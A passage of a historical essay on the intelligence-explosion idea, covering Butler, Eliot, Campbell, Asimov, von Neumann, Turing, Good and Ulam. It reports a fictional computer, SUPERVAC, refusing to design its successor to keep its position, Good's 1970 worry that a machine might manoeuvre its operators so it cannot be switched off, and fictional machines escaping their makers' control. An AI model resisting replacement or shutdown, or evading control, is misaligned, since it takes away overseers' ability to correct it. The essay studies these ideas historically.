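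Butler's 1863 letter is poor evidence that he expected machines to take over, because he later called the idea absurd. It is still a reasonable first entry in a history of arguments, since an argument can be just as important if its author meant it as a joke. lukeprog places the letter first in his timeline of ideas about AI risk, and writes that Butler "worries" about machines replacing humanity and recommends giving them up. Alan Turing referred to Butler's work in the 1950s when he discussed machines taking control.

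### Eliot's unconscious successors

George Eliot's last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), consists of essays by an imaginary scholar who studies the human species through the odd behaviour of individuals. In the penultimate chapter, "Shadows of the Coming Race", he talks with his friend Trost, who is confident that ours will become the best of all possible worlds before the solar system ends. Trost hopes that machines will spare people unpleasant work, and the narrator wonders how far this would go.

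He imagines machines that develop "conditions of self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction". They take over low-skilled work first, then more skilled work, until even the most intellectual people have nothing left to do and fade "like the flame of a candle in the sunlight". People become "pale, pulpy, and cretinous" on the way to extinction. In 1863, Butler had expected people to be safe because machines would need their help, but Eliot's machines don't need it.

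Eliot's most original addition is that the machines feel nothing. Butler's machines of 1863 enjoy perpetual calm, which implies that they feel something. Eliot's narrator describes a planet full of beings "blind and deaf as the inmost rock" that carry out changes as intricate as those of human language. There might be silent speeches and discussions, with no consciousness "even to enjoy the silence". On this view, consciousness may be an "idle parasite" that a more efficient race would do without.

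How well a machine performs intellectual work is a separate question from whether it experiences anything. Superintelligence, as Nick Bostrom and others define it, depends only on performance, so Eliot's machines could qualify without being conscious. Their lack of consciousness does change what is at stake when machines replace people. A reader could accept Butler's "glorious creatures" as worthy heirs, but it is much harder to be pleased for heirs that experience nothing. In 1970 Good considered the prospect of unconscious machines replacing people, which he called a "zombie world". He gave such a world a value of zero, which he thought was still better than a society in which most people live in misery.

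Butler believed that Eliot had "cribbed" from *Erewhon*. The two works are similar, especially in their treatment of the decay of the human body, and *Erewhon* had been in print for seven years. But Eliot had read Darwin within days of publication, and she was a close friend of the philosopher Herbert Spencer, an early supporter of evolution. Her partner, George Henry Lewes, was writing about whether animals are machines. When Trost asks her narrator where he got his ideas, the narrator answers that they seem to be "flying around in the air with other germs". Butler's own experience should have made him cautious, because many readers had taken *Erewhon* for an imitation of Edward Bulwer-Lytton's 1871 novel *The Coming Race*, to which Eliot's title alludes. He replied in his second preface that he had nearly finished his book before he saw the first advertisement for Bulwer-Lytton's, and that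 the resemblances had surprised him. Eliot could surely have arrived at similar ideas independently by 1879, as Butler and Bulwer-Lytton had in 1871.

Eliot goes further than Butler on the first two parts of the five-part test, because her machines outdo people even at the most intellectual work. They also make more of their own kind, which Čapek's Robots, forty years later, cannot do. But no machine in Eliot's account studies its own construction in order to build a better one. Without that step, gains do not compound, and there is no reason to expect sudden change.

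In 1891 the American author Wilford Hall stated the missing step, but only to dismiss it. He defended divine creation by comparing God with an inventor. He was apparently willing to imagine a machine that reproduced itself, but he thought it obvious that no inventor expects a machine "to evolve other inventions even still more complex than itself". In 1932 John W. Campbell published a magazine story in which machines do this.

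## Machines that design better machines in magazine fiction

Campbell had at least one predecessor. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of self-reproducing machines in early twentieth-century fiction and science, describes "Automata", a story that the British writer S. Fowler Wright published in the American magazine *Weird Tales* in 1929. Wright follows the accelerating technology of his own day into the far future. Machines stop needing people to service them, begin to reproduce and then design their own offspring, and the human race dies out. Like Butler, Wright suggests that only the destruction of the world's machinery could have prevented this. In a comparison close to Yudkowsky's sense of the event horizon, he likens his contemporaries to the first ape that pulled branches together for shelter, which could never have imagined a cathedral dome.

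Wright's machines therefore design new machines, which Butler's and Eliot's never do. It is less clear whether each generation is better at designing than the one before, and if it isn't, the gains need not compound. Campbell's machines do become better designers, within days.

### "The Last Evolution"

Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932) starts with machines that are already cleverer than people. By 2538 they do all the work, and the human population has fallen from nearly ten billion to two million, most of whom fill their time with games and athletics. A few people still do science alongside the machines, which reason in sure, logical steps and always reach the right conclusion eventually, though a person may leap to it sooner without knowing why. According to Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity*, Campbell was 22 when the story came out in *Amazing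 Stories*. He later became one of the most influential editors in science fiction.

Then a hundred ships arrive from another star, carrying invaders Campbell calls the Outsiders. The Outsiders sweep parts of Earth with pale green beams that kill every living thing, down to the microbes, but leave machines unharmed. The machines, which have never fought a war, improvise weapons from blasting explosives and furnace heaters. They bring down all the ships, but their scouts report that nearly ten thousand more will arrive within days.

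Roal, one of the two greatest human scientists, tells the machines that they are far more intelligent than people and can change themselves overnight. A machine called X-5638 has just done so by working out how the Outsiders' force-screen operates and building one for itself out of elements in the soil. The machines still lack the Outsiders' source of power, the complete annihilation of matter, which scientists on Earth have known about for six hundred years but have not learned how to use.

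Roal and his colleague Trest lead two small groups that study this energy and the green beams. Nearly all the machines, directed by one named MX-3401, work on a new kind of brain that will hold all of science at once. They finish it in a day and call it F-1. As soon as F-1 becomes conscious, it asks Roal what he is thinking.

Roal is thinking about hydrogen. Its electron falls towards the proton in steps, giving off a flash of radiation at each one, and then stops, although the two particles attract each other and would destroy each other if they met. He guesses that if the electron got past this barrier, the particles might bend space so sharply that they would end up in a new space of their own. F-1 replies that no logic could reach this idea, but that everything fits when it works backwards from it.

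F-1 then builds F-2, a much smaller machine that runs on the annihilation of matter. Starting it up burns out F-1's generators. F-2 says that F-1 could be repaired but adds, "It is not worth it, my type is better", and dissolves F-1 with a beam of light. F-2 then builds C-R-U-1, a ruler machine to coordinate the defence.

F-2 also reproduces the green beam and wrongly concludes that no screen can stop it. Almost ten thousand small machines fly out to meet the fleet and kill the crews of dozens of ships before the Outsiders put up a screen that blocks the beam. The remaining 9,633 ships break through and sweep the Earth from pole to pole. F-2 discovers the screen too late to save anyone except Roal and Trest, who shelter with it under a black dome while everything else on Earth dies.

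Under the dome, Roal says that people were always parasites and that the machines will carry evolution further. He imagines a final kind of machine, still far off, made of "pure, living force", and F-2 goes outside to build it.

| Machine | Who builds it | Time taken | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-1 | Nearly all the machines, under MX-3401 | A day | A single brain that holds all of science |
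| F-2 | F-1 | Not stated, but one short burst of work | Power from annihilating matter, and unlimited memory |
| The white globe | F-2 | Several hours for a huge power station, then half an hour | A mind made of force, which attacks F-2 |
| The golden globe | F-2, with the same power station | Ready by sunrise | A mind made of force, which goes on growing by itself |

The white globe tells F-2 that things made of matter are inefficient and that it can exist alone. It fires at F-2 and misses, and a stronger beam from the power station destroys the globe. F-2 tries again and makes a golden globe, which doubles in size while Roal, Trest and the machines watch, then flies off to meet the Outsiders' fleet. It turns the flagship inside out and back again without damaging it, freezes everything on board forever, and orders the fleet to go home.

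F-2 writes all this down 125,000 years later, when many millions of force-beings live in the solar system. They have replaced the metal machines as completely as those machines replaced people. F-2 is only the last of its own type, not "the last thinking machine on Earth" that Boing Boing calls it. It is worn and oxidised, and it regards its type as poor and inefficient.

### A loop with a human link

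The story easily passes the first three parts of the five-part test. Its minds are artificial, Roal says they surpass people, and they design their successors. It is less clear whether their gains compound, because the steps do not get steadily shorter. It takes nearly all the machines a day to build F-1, which then builds F-2 alone and apparently much faster. But F-2 needs most of a day and a night, a power station almost 500 feet high and two attempts to make the golden globe.

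The gains get larger. The machines that F-2 helps to equip lose their battle against the fleet, and a day later the golden globe defeats the same fleet alone. F-2 reports no further advance in the next 125,000 years and describes the force-beings as eternal and omniscient. Campbell evidently meant the "last" in his title literally. The story describes an intelligence explosion that reaches a limit, which the definition allows.

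The future in the story is partly predictable, since Roal foresees a being of pure force. But he thinks it "far from us still", and it arrives the next morning. The golden globe tells the Outsiders that its intelligence is beyond their comprehension, and F-2 says almost nothing about what the force-beings have done with their time. To explain how readers could know any of this, Campbell has one of the force-beings carry F-2's record back into the past, where an unnamed person publishes it as fiction so as not to rob them of hope.

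"The Last Evolution" therefore meets all five conditions, thirty-three years before Good's paper, but Campbell's loop differs from Good's because the next generation of machines twice starts from a human hunch. F-1 can check Roal's idea about hydrogen but could not think of it, so it falls short of Good's ultraintelligent machine. Later, under the dome, F-2 tells the two men that their swift brains have leapt ahead and that it will now build what they have hinted at.

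It is hard to tell how much the hunches matter. If machines always reach the right conclusion eventually, as F-2 claims early in the story, then Roal only saves them time, though they have little of it with a fleet on the way. If logic could never have reached Roal's idea, as F-1 says, the machines might have been stuck without him. Campbell never tests this, because the improvements stop at about the point where the humans do.

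The attack also matters because the machines, which have been thinking for themselves since 2500 at the latest, build nothing like F-1 until the Outsiders force them to. Good's argument rests on what a machine could do, but a machine able to design a better one may have no reason to do so. Chalmers allows for this by listing "disinterest" among the things that could prevent an explosion.

### Loyalty between generations

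Campbell's machines never turn against people. They were built to cooperate, and they struggle to believe that anyone would destroy others just to take what they have. They try to save humanity and fail, and F-2 promises the last two men that it will continue in the spirit of their race. Aliens do all the killing of humans, and they have hardly any intelligent machines of their own. Although just as many people die as in *R.U.R.*, the story is much more optimistic about artificial minds.

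The machines treat each other less kindly. F-2, the narrator, decides that F-1 belongs to an inferior type and is not worth repairing. Soon afterwards, the white globe judges F-2 similarly. F-2 recounts its treatment of F-1 as routine, but describes its own encounter with the globe as a narrow escape.

The white globe is the story's closest parallel to the modern fear of a machine that escapes its maker's control, though readers can easily miss this because the maker is also a machine. F-2 has built something that may be cleverer than itself, and it cannot be sure of the globe's goals. People would be in the same position if they built a superintelligence. The problem recurs each time one generation of machines designs the next, so loyal machines in one generation do not guarantee loyal machines in the next.

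F-2 survives partly because it moves out of the way in time and partly because the power station is still stronger than the new white globe. The station might have lost that advantage if the white globe had been able to grow first, as the golden one does. The golden globe says that F-2 "came near destroying all things". Campbell doesn't explain what F-2 changes before its second attempt, so the story doesn't show why control fails the first time and succeeds the second.

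### "The Machine" and other magazine stories

In 1935 Campbell returned to the premise without the aliens. "The Machine", the first of three linked stories, appeared in the February issue of *Astounding* under the pen name Don A. Stuart, according to Telltale Books' *The Machine*. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* summarizes the plot: a human-like race on a distant planet designs a thinking machine and sets it the task of making better versions of itself. The premise is closer to Good's argument because self-improvement is the whole purpose of the project rather than an emergency measure in a war.

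The improved machine then looks after all the race's basic needs, and its makers gradually lose their intelligence, civility and ability to care for themselves. They start to treat the machine as a god. It decides that its presence is bad for them and leaves the planet so that they can learn to live independently again. The recursion explains where such a capable servant came from, but the story is about dependence, as Butler's "Book of the Machines" had been. It is unclear from the summary whether the machine's gains compounded or how long they took.

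In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), as in "The Last Evolution", machines begin designing other machines during a war, but here they are not loyal to people. Western forces near the end of a long war build killer robots that can repair and manufacture themselves. The robots become too dangerous for their designers to approach, so people leave them to reproduce unsupervised, and in time they begin to design new kinds of killer that look more and more human. The robots are designing their own successors outside human control, but looking more human helps those successors get close to their victims and need not make them better at designing robots.

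Other writers of the period used parts of the idea. In Laurence Manning's "The Call of the Mech-Men" (1933), alien robots are amused that humans consider themselves the masters of their machines, when humans feed and tend the machines and improve them every year. The joke is Butler's, and people still do all the designing. The robots in Joseph E. Kelleam's "Rust" (1939) outlive humanity and try to build more of their kind before they corrode, but they fail, much as Čapek's Robots do. In Anatoly Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island" (1958), an inventor releases self-copying robots on an island to compete with one another, and one of the evolved machines kills him. The crabs improve through competition, as Marshall's imaginary machines did in the 1860s, rather than by designing their successors.

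### "The Last Question": recursion without an explosion

Asimov's *The Last Question* extends Campbell's loop over ten trillion years. The story, published in *Science Fiction Quarterly* in November 1956, begins in 2061 with Multivac, a computer several miles long. Multivac adjusts and corrects itself because no human could do it quickly or well enough. Two slightly drunk technicians ask it whether the increase in entropy that will eventually put out every star can ever be reversed. It answers that it has insufficient data.

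In scene after scene, people ask Multivac's successors the same question and get the same answer. Multivac gives way to planetary computers that cover a hundred square miles, then to a Galactic AC a thousand feet across, and later to a Universal AC that looks like a two-foot globe and exists mostly outside ordinary space. By then humans have long since stopped helping to design or build the machines. Each Universal AC designs and builds the next one, which is more capable and absorbs all its predecessor's data.

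Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" clearly depicts recursive self-improvement, and it ends in a superintelligence that outlasts the universe. But it doesn't depict an intelligence explosion, because each Universal AC works for a million years or more before it can build a better one. If each machine had needed only half as long as the one before, a series that began with a million-year step would have ended within two million years, however many machines it contained. Asimov's intervals show no sign of shrinking. A later machine, the Cosmic AC, says it has been working on the title question for a hundred billion years, which suggests that the intervals get longer.

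The pace is slow because each machine has to collect the data for its successor's design. More intelligence may help it use the data, but apparently does not make the data arrive any faster. Real self-improvement could be delayed in a similar way if every new design depended on slow experiments. The ending complicates this explanation, because AC still has no answer after the last star has gone out and it has collected all the data there is. It finds one only after working through all the possible relations between the facts, which requires more thought but no more data.

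The rapid growth in the story is in the human population, which doubles every ten years once computers have made people immortal. A man in one scene calculates that, after filling our galaxy, humanity will fill a thousand galaxies in a hundred years, a million in a thousand years and the known universe in ten thousand. His first figure is right, because ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, but the others greatly underestimate the growth. His companion has just put the number of galaxies at a hundred billion, and a population that doubles every ten years would fill them all in about 370 years.

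The characters can also forecast too much to fit the test well. The technicians of 2061 correctly predict that the stars will go out and roughly when. They can't foresee that AC will respond by saying "Let there be light" and starting the universe again. Nobody in the story has reason to fear the machines, and the last human minds merge with AC willingly.

### Whether science fiction came first

In his *Introduction* to a journal issue on Chalmers's article, Awret (2012) quotes Good's argument and writes that the underlying idea has always captured the imagination of science fiction writers. His examples are "The Last Evolution", "The Last Question" and Robert Heinlein's 1952 essay "Where To?", and he refers readers to Damien Broderick's article in the same issue. Chalmers accepts that many of the key ideas have old antecedents, but he found few recursive explosions among Broderick's examples.

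Some of this disagreement arises because "singularity" has several meanings. Broderick (2012), in *Terrible Angels*, starts from accelerating change, "a curve of change" that is still remaking the future. Many stories are about that, but far fewer are about Good's loop, which is the kind Chalmers is counting.

The magazine stories support Chalmers on how common this idea is in fiction. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* surveys eleven American, British and Russian magazine stories from 1929 to 1958, chosen because they involve machines that reproduce or evolve. Going by its descriptions, machines successfully design their own successors in only four: "Automata", "The Last Evolution", "The Machine" and "Second Variety". The list is incomplete, since it omits "The Last Question", but the way the stories were chosen should make the idea look more common than it is in science fiction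 as a whole. Of the four, only "The Last Evolution" clearly has gains that grow from one generation to the next and lead to a superintelligence within a few days.

Chalmers is also right that Campbell comes closest, but he summarizes the plot inaccurately. He writes that humans defend themselves by "designing systems that design ever smarter systems", which finally win the war. In the story, machines design F-1 under another machine's direction, while the human scientists work on other problems. The golden globe does drive off the Outsiders, but by then only two people are left. Both corrections make the story a better match for the later idea than Chalmers suggests, because human engineers have already stopped doing the design work before the intelligence explosion starts.

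One clear example is enough to show who came first, and Awret has one in Campbell. His case for Asimov is weaker because "The Last Question" has machines designing better machines but no intelligence explosion. Campbell may have picked up the idea from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who taught him at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But Wiener's book on cybernetics did not appear until 1948, and nothing in Campbell's story suggests Wiener's influence.

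Roal expects the machines to advance because they can rebuild themselves overnight, while flesh needs thousands of years for a single step. This claim is about speed, and it would be just as true of machines that were no better at design than their makers. Good's argument depends on a reason Campbell does not give, that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Good remarked in the same paper that this point was seldom made outside science fiction.

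## The intelligence explosion as an argument, 1948 to 1965

In Campbell's story, Roal has a reason for expecting the machines to advance, but the plot doesn't depend on whether it is a good one. Between 1948 and 1965, John von Neumann, Alan Turing and I. J. Good gave reasons meant to apply to real machines. Von Neumann showed how a machine could build another one just as complicated as itself. Turing expected thinking machines to overtake people, and Good argued that machines able to design better machines would start a runaway process.

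### Von Neumann's critical size

*The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (von Neumann, 1948), presented at the Hixon Symposium, a meeting about how the brain works, set out a simple argument that a machine could never build anything better than itself. If automaton A builds automaton B, A must contain a complete description of B, as well as equipment for reading the description and carrying it out. A should therefore be more complicated than B, and a line of machines that build machines should get simpler with every generation. Living things, however, have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution they have become more complicated.

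Von Neumann resolved the conflict with an imaginary machine that floats in a reservoir among loose parts of about a dozen kinds:

1. A constructor, A, reads an instruction and builds whatever the instruction describes.
2. A copier, B, duplicates any instruction without acting on it.
3. A controller, C, has A build the new machine and B copy the instruction, then inserts the copy into the new machine and sets it loose.
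4. These three units together make up a machine, D. Someone writes an instruction that describes D and inserts it into D.

The completed machine builds another exactly like itself, including the instruction. The reasoning isn't circular, because D exists before anyone writes its description. The machine first follows the instruction and then copies it, so the instruction never has to contain a description of itself. Von Neumann compared the instruction to a gene.

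The scheme also allows for inherited changes. An instruction might describe D plus an extra device, F. If an accident alters the part about F, the machine can still reproduce and passes on the alteration. Accidents to the part about D usually prevent reproduction. Von Neumann concluded that there is a minimum level of complication below which machines can build only simpler machines. Above it, they can reproduce themselves or even build "higher entities".

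In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann put this more strongly. Above a critical size, which he guessed was in the millions of parts, the process of machines building machines "can become explosive" under the right arrangements, and each machine will produce others more complex and more capable than itself. In his timeline, lukeprog says this came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion.

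The wording is certainly close, and the substance is fairly close too, because von Neumann used "complication" to mean the difficulty of a thing's purposeful operations, which has more to do with ability than with the number of parts. But he pointed out that a constructor can build something larger and more complex than itself only if it receives a correspondingly larger instruction, and he did not explain how a machine would write a better instruction than the one it was given.

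In nature, chance alters the instructions and selection keeps the useful alterations. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, notes from Binghamton University, this process was von Neumann's real subject, and he was looking for the minimum complexity at which it can begin. His machines therefore have more in common with Marshall's, which improved by accident, than with Good's. He also warned that the claim would stay vague until somebody defined complication correctly, as physicists had eventually done with energy and entropy.

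The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who took part in the discussion after von Neumann's 1948 paper, came close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. A LessWrong post, *A passage from McCulloch (1952) that nearly suggests Good's intelligence explosion of 1959*, quotes him as saying that a self-reproducing machine able to learn could make other machines better adapted to their environment. The improvement would then come from what the machine had learned rather than from an accident. This falls short of Good's idea because a machine better adapted to its environment need not be better at designing machines.

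### Turing on the radio

Turing presented *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester. He thought that once machine thinking had started, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He therefore thought people should expect them to take control at some stage, as Butler described in *Erewhon*.

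Turing's two reasons concern machines learning, not machines designing better machines. Immortal scholars would also grow wiser by talking to one another, perhaps for centuries, but they would still have the brains they started with. Turing therefore predicts a takeover without an intelligence explosion. He also assumes that machines that out-think people would rule them, although a cleverer adviser does not automatically become the master. He uses Butler's *Erewhon* only to show his listeners what a takeover might look like, not to support this assumption or any other part of his argument.

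The mathematician Max Newman, a regular member of the panel, had suggested to Good in 1946 that mathematicians might use an electronic computer as "rough paper". Only a small group of people took thinking machines seriously, and it is hard to say which of them had an idea first. Good later traced his own version to a book review he published in 1951, the year *The '51 Society* began.

### Good's explosion before 1965

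Good gave a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958, and the company issued it the following June as a report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). Most of it is about perceptrons, machines proposed by Frank Rosenblatt that would learn to tell shapes apart without precise programming. But Good also wrote that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine", and that an "explosion" would clearly occur at this point. He predicted that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. He thought the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

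Von Neumann had used almost the same word in his Illinois lectures ten years earlier, but Good probably did not take it from him. The lectures were not published until 1966, in a posthumous book, and von Neumann's name does not appear in the hundred or so references in Good's 1965 paper.

The 1959 report also defines learning in a way that helps to explain what a machine must improve. Good says that an organisation learns if it uses experience to improve its procedure for achieving some aim. The method it uses to make these improvements is itself a procedure, of "type II", and learning of type II means improving that method, "and so on". For example, a chess player who studies her lost games is learning. If she finds a better way of studying them, she is learning at type II, and these gains can compound because every later game will teach her more.

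Good also noticed that a machine rewarding itself for finding a better way to classify things has to recognise that the new way is better. Programmers could write a test for this for points that fell into clusters, but it was much harder in more general cases. A machine designing its successor would face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described a route to the explosion. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably build one with that of a baby, and for a small percentage more, one with that of "the baby Newton and better". They would then educate this machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, far faster than it ever had. He guessed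 that all this would happen in 1978.

### The argument of 1965

Good's best-known version appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It came out in 1965 in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*, but he had finished the first draft in April 1963 and changed it only slightly in May 1964. The explosion takes up a few paragraphs of a paper nearly sixty pages long, which is mainly about how a brain or a machine might store and recall meanings. The argument has four steps:

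1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

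This passage does not prove that an explosion will happen, although Gizmodo calls it "a simple and elegant proof". Its first step defines a machine that may never exist, so Good has to argue separately that people could build one. He does this by comparing electronic components with neurons.

The second step is true but incomplete, because designing a machine also takes experiments, materials and money. A designer who thinks a thousand times faster may still have to wait a month for a test result, much as Asimov's computers had to wait for data.

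The condition about docility is odd, because it relies on the machine to explain how to control it. In 1959, Good had wanted the builders to give the machines the right aim beforehand, which seems safer. He later became more cautious, and in a 1970 paper that lukeprog quotes, he warned that people could not simply rely on switching off the power. The machine might recommend older men who were not worried about losing their jobs as its operators, and then replace them with robots.

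### The premise Good left out

In the third step, "even better machines" has no stated point of comparison. The definition guarantees only that an ultraintelligent machine designs better than people do. If the first such machine is the best that people can build, it can presumably design a second that surpasses it, because it is a better designer than they are. The second machine also designs better than any person, but the definition does not guarantee that it can design anything better than itself.

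Good's argument therefore also needs the premise that the gains do not shrink at each round as they do in McDermott's series. How long each round takes matters too. In the made-up cases below, the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 points on some scale of intelligence, the first gain is 10 points, and the first round takes a year.

| Size of each gain | Length of each round | Score after ten rounds | Time taken |
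|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the current score | One year | 259 | 10 years |
| A tenth of the current score | Half as long as the round before | 259 | Just under 2 years |
| Half the previous gain | One year | Just under 120 | 10 years |
| Always 10 points | Twice as long as the round before | 200 | 1,023 years |

Good's first three steps are true in every row, since each machine surpasses people and designs a better one. The first two rows describe an explosion. In the second, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, which is a finite-time singularity. In the third row, the machines never reach 120. In the fourth, the gains do not shrink, but the eleventh round alone would take 1,024 years. Good rules out the last two rows with the word "unquestionably", without giving a reason. Later writers tried to replace invented numbers like these with measurements.

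Good had considered limits to machine intelligence, but mostly ones below the level of gifted people. In his 1962 essay, he allowed that machines might turn out to be merely "fantastically useful" for retrieving information. They would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. In that case, he said, the main hope of an explosion would lie in specially bred men and women. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. A ceiling below the level of gifted people would prevent anyone from building an ultraintelligent machine. The gap in his argument concerns a ceiling above that level, which would let the process start and then stop it.

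He came closer to this in a footnote, where he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise and become "mentally unbalanced". That would explain why people are not much more intelligent. He preferred other explanations, such as that a person with a larger head would be top-heavy. This is a reasonable reply, since a machine would not have that problem, but it removes only one reason for expecting a limit.

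An editorial note at the end of the essay makes the stronger objection that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The note's example is psychical research, but the point would apply equally to designing a better intelligence. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a more intelligent machine may need all its extra ability just to keep improving at the same rate.

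### Bowden's objection

B. V. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. I. J. Good took this as a sign that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost.

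Good doesn't explain why doubling the cost would be enough. He estimates that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, so doubling the budget would presumably buy twice as many. Yet he mentions that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human, and jokes that some whales may be ultraintelligent. If they are not, intelligence depends on more than the number of neurons, and twice the money might buy a larger brain that is not much cleverer.

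Speed would support Good's reply better than size does. He expected computers to handle pulses about a million times faster than the brain. A machine that matched a person's thinking but ran a million times faster would complete a year of thought in about half a minute, and Bowden's usual method cannot produce a person who thinks that fast. Good did not make this argument, however, and he noted that the brain makes up for its slowness by doing an enormous number of things at once.

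Bowden's objection was about value for money, and Good also tried to estimate what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth. He started from another writer's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes", because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or £100 million, to build it. On these figures, the spending would be worthwhile even if the chance of success were only one in a billion.

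But Good added that the machine's value could be positive or negative, because the human race might become redundant. If the machine is equally likely to be worth plus or minus a megakeynes, its expected value is zero, and no amount of spending is justified. The calculation therefore depends entirely on whether people can control the machine, so it is surprising that Good begins the paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on building one early.

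### The machine that would not design its successor

Good did not claim to have thought of the intelligence explosion first. He found it curious that the idea rarely appeared outside science fiction, and added that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". He mentioned a story, without giving its author or title, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job.

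The best candidate is "Day of Reckoning" by Jackson W. Granholm, which appeared in the magazine *Computers and Automation* in July 1956. Ptak (2011) summarises it on a blog about science books. The staff of a computer called SUPERVAC prepare it for a great problem as if for a rocket launch, then ask it for the detailed design of its "superior successor". SUPERVAC, which had worked perfectly until then, becomes erratic. After about twelve hours, it prints "RECKON HAVE EXCELLENT POSITION HERE", as it does not wish to give up its position.

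The plot matches Good's description closely, and Good published an article in the same magazine in 1959, so he could easily have seen the story. The identification is likely but unconfirmed, because Ptak does not connect the story with Good and another author might have made the same joke.

If this is the right story, it fails the third part of the five-part test, because an intelligence explosion appears in it only as a request that the machine refuses. Good nevertheless treats the refusal as a serious objection. He had raised the possibility of a selfish machine in 1962, without mentioning a story, and his answer both times was that the machine could improve itself instead. In the 1965 version, it could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

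This answer works only if the machine cares about nothing but keeping its job. A machine that cared about staying the way it is would have as much reason to refuse changes that made it unrecognisable. It might also worry that its improved self would want different things, much as F-2 could not be sure what the white globe would want. Somebody also has to supply the new equipment. A computer that grows by adding more of the same parts becomes more powerful but not better designed, and its growth depends on its owners' budget.

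In this answer, Good took an obstacle from the story, stated it in general terms, and looked for a way round it. He did not treat the story as evidence that a real machine would refuse, or that an intelligence explosion was likely.

### A forecast for the twentieth century

In the conclusions of the 1965 paper, Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. This was more cautious than his guess of 1978, but it was also wrong, because no machine came close to meeting his definition by the end of the century.

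The failure counts against Good as a forecaster of dates, but not very heavily, because someone who gives an event a 60 per cent chance should expect to be wrong four times in ten. It does not count against the four steps of his argument, which include no dates and describe what would happen if such a machine existed. Good used "unquestionably" for that conditional claim and "more probable than not" for the separate claim that the machine would exist by 2000.

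Good's ideas about how the machine would work have held up better than his predictions of when it would arrive. He expected it to contain a very large artificial neural network, to learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement, and to handle ordinary language well. These features are all familiar from present-day AI, unlike the tiny radio transmitters he suggested the artificial neurons might use to communicate. He refused to guess how later machines would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design them, and he said that the intelligence explosion would transform society in an "unimaginable" way. Vinge later made this limit on prediction the central meaning of "singularity".

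### Premises that critics can deny separately

Fiction had described machines that design better machines before 1965. Good's contribution was to argue from general premises instead of telling a story. "The Last Evolution" depends on an alien fleet, a guess about hydrogen and a day of frantic work. If the guess is bad physics, the story becomes less convincing, but that doesn't show whether machines could improve their own designs. Good's argument applies to any machine that fits his definition, whoever builds it and for whatever purpose.

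Critics can also reject one premise and accept the rest. Someone who believes that machines will never match gifted people denies that anything will fit Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. An engineer who has waited months for a prototype may object that design is only partly an intellectual activity. Bowden doubted that anyone would have a reason to pay for the first machine, and Granholm's SUPERVAC could do the work but would not. The editorial note of 1962 suggests that progress might be slow even for a very intelligent machine. This objection applies only to the premise that Good left out, so a critic who agrees with it can accept the rest of his reasoning, including the ultraintelligent machine, and still not expect an explosion.

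## Vernor Vinge and the singularity as a limit on prediction

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) took up the limit on prediction that Good had mentioned in passing. He taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000 and, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, began publishing science fiction in 1965. He made "singularity" a common name for the arrival of superhuman minds, though the word had already appeared in an obituary.

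### Ulam's sentence

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, von Neumann's friend for 25 years, wrote the obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam mentions a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

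The report is one sentence in a memoir nearly fifty pages long. It does not mention intelligent machines or make clear which of the two men used the phrase, although Vinge later quoted it as a paraphrase of von Neumann. The exact wording may not mean much either, because Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter of 30 December that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline.

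Still, "essential singularity" has a precise meaning that both men knew. Near an essential singularity, a function does not approach any limit, not even infinity, whereas 1/x grows without limit in magnitude near zero. The standard example is e^(1/x), which grows without limit as x approaches zero from above but falls towards zero as x approaches from below. If the phrase was more than a figure of speech, it suggests a future that cannot be predicted by extending trends, rather than one in which everything becomes infinite.

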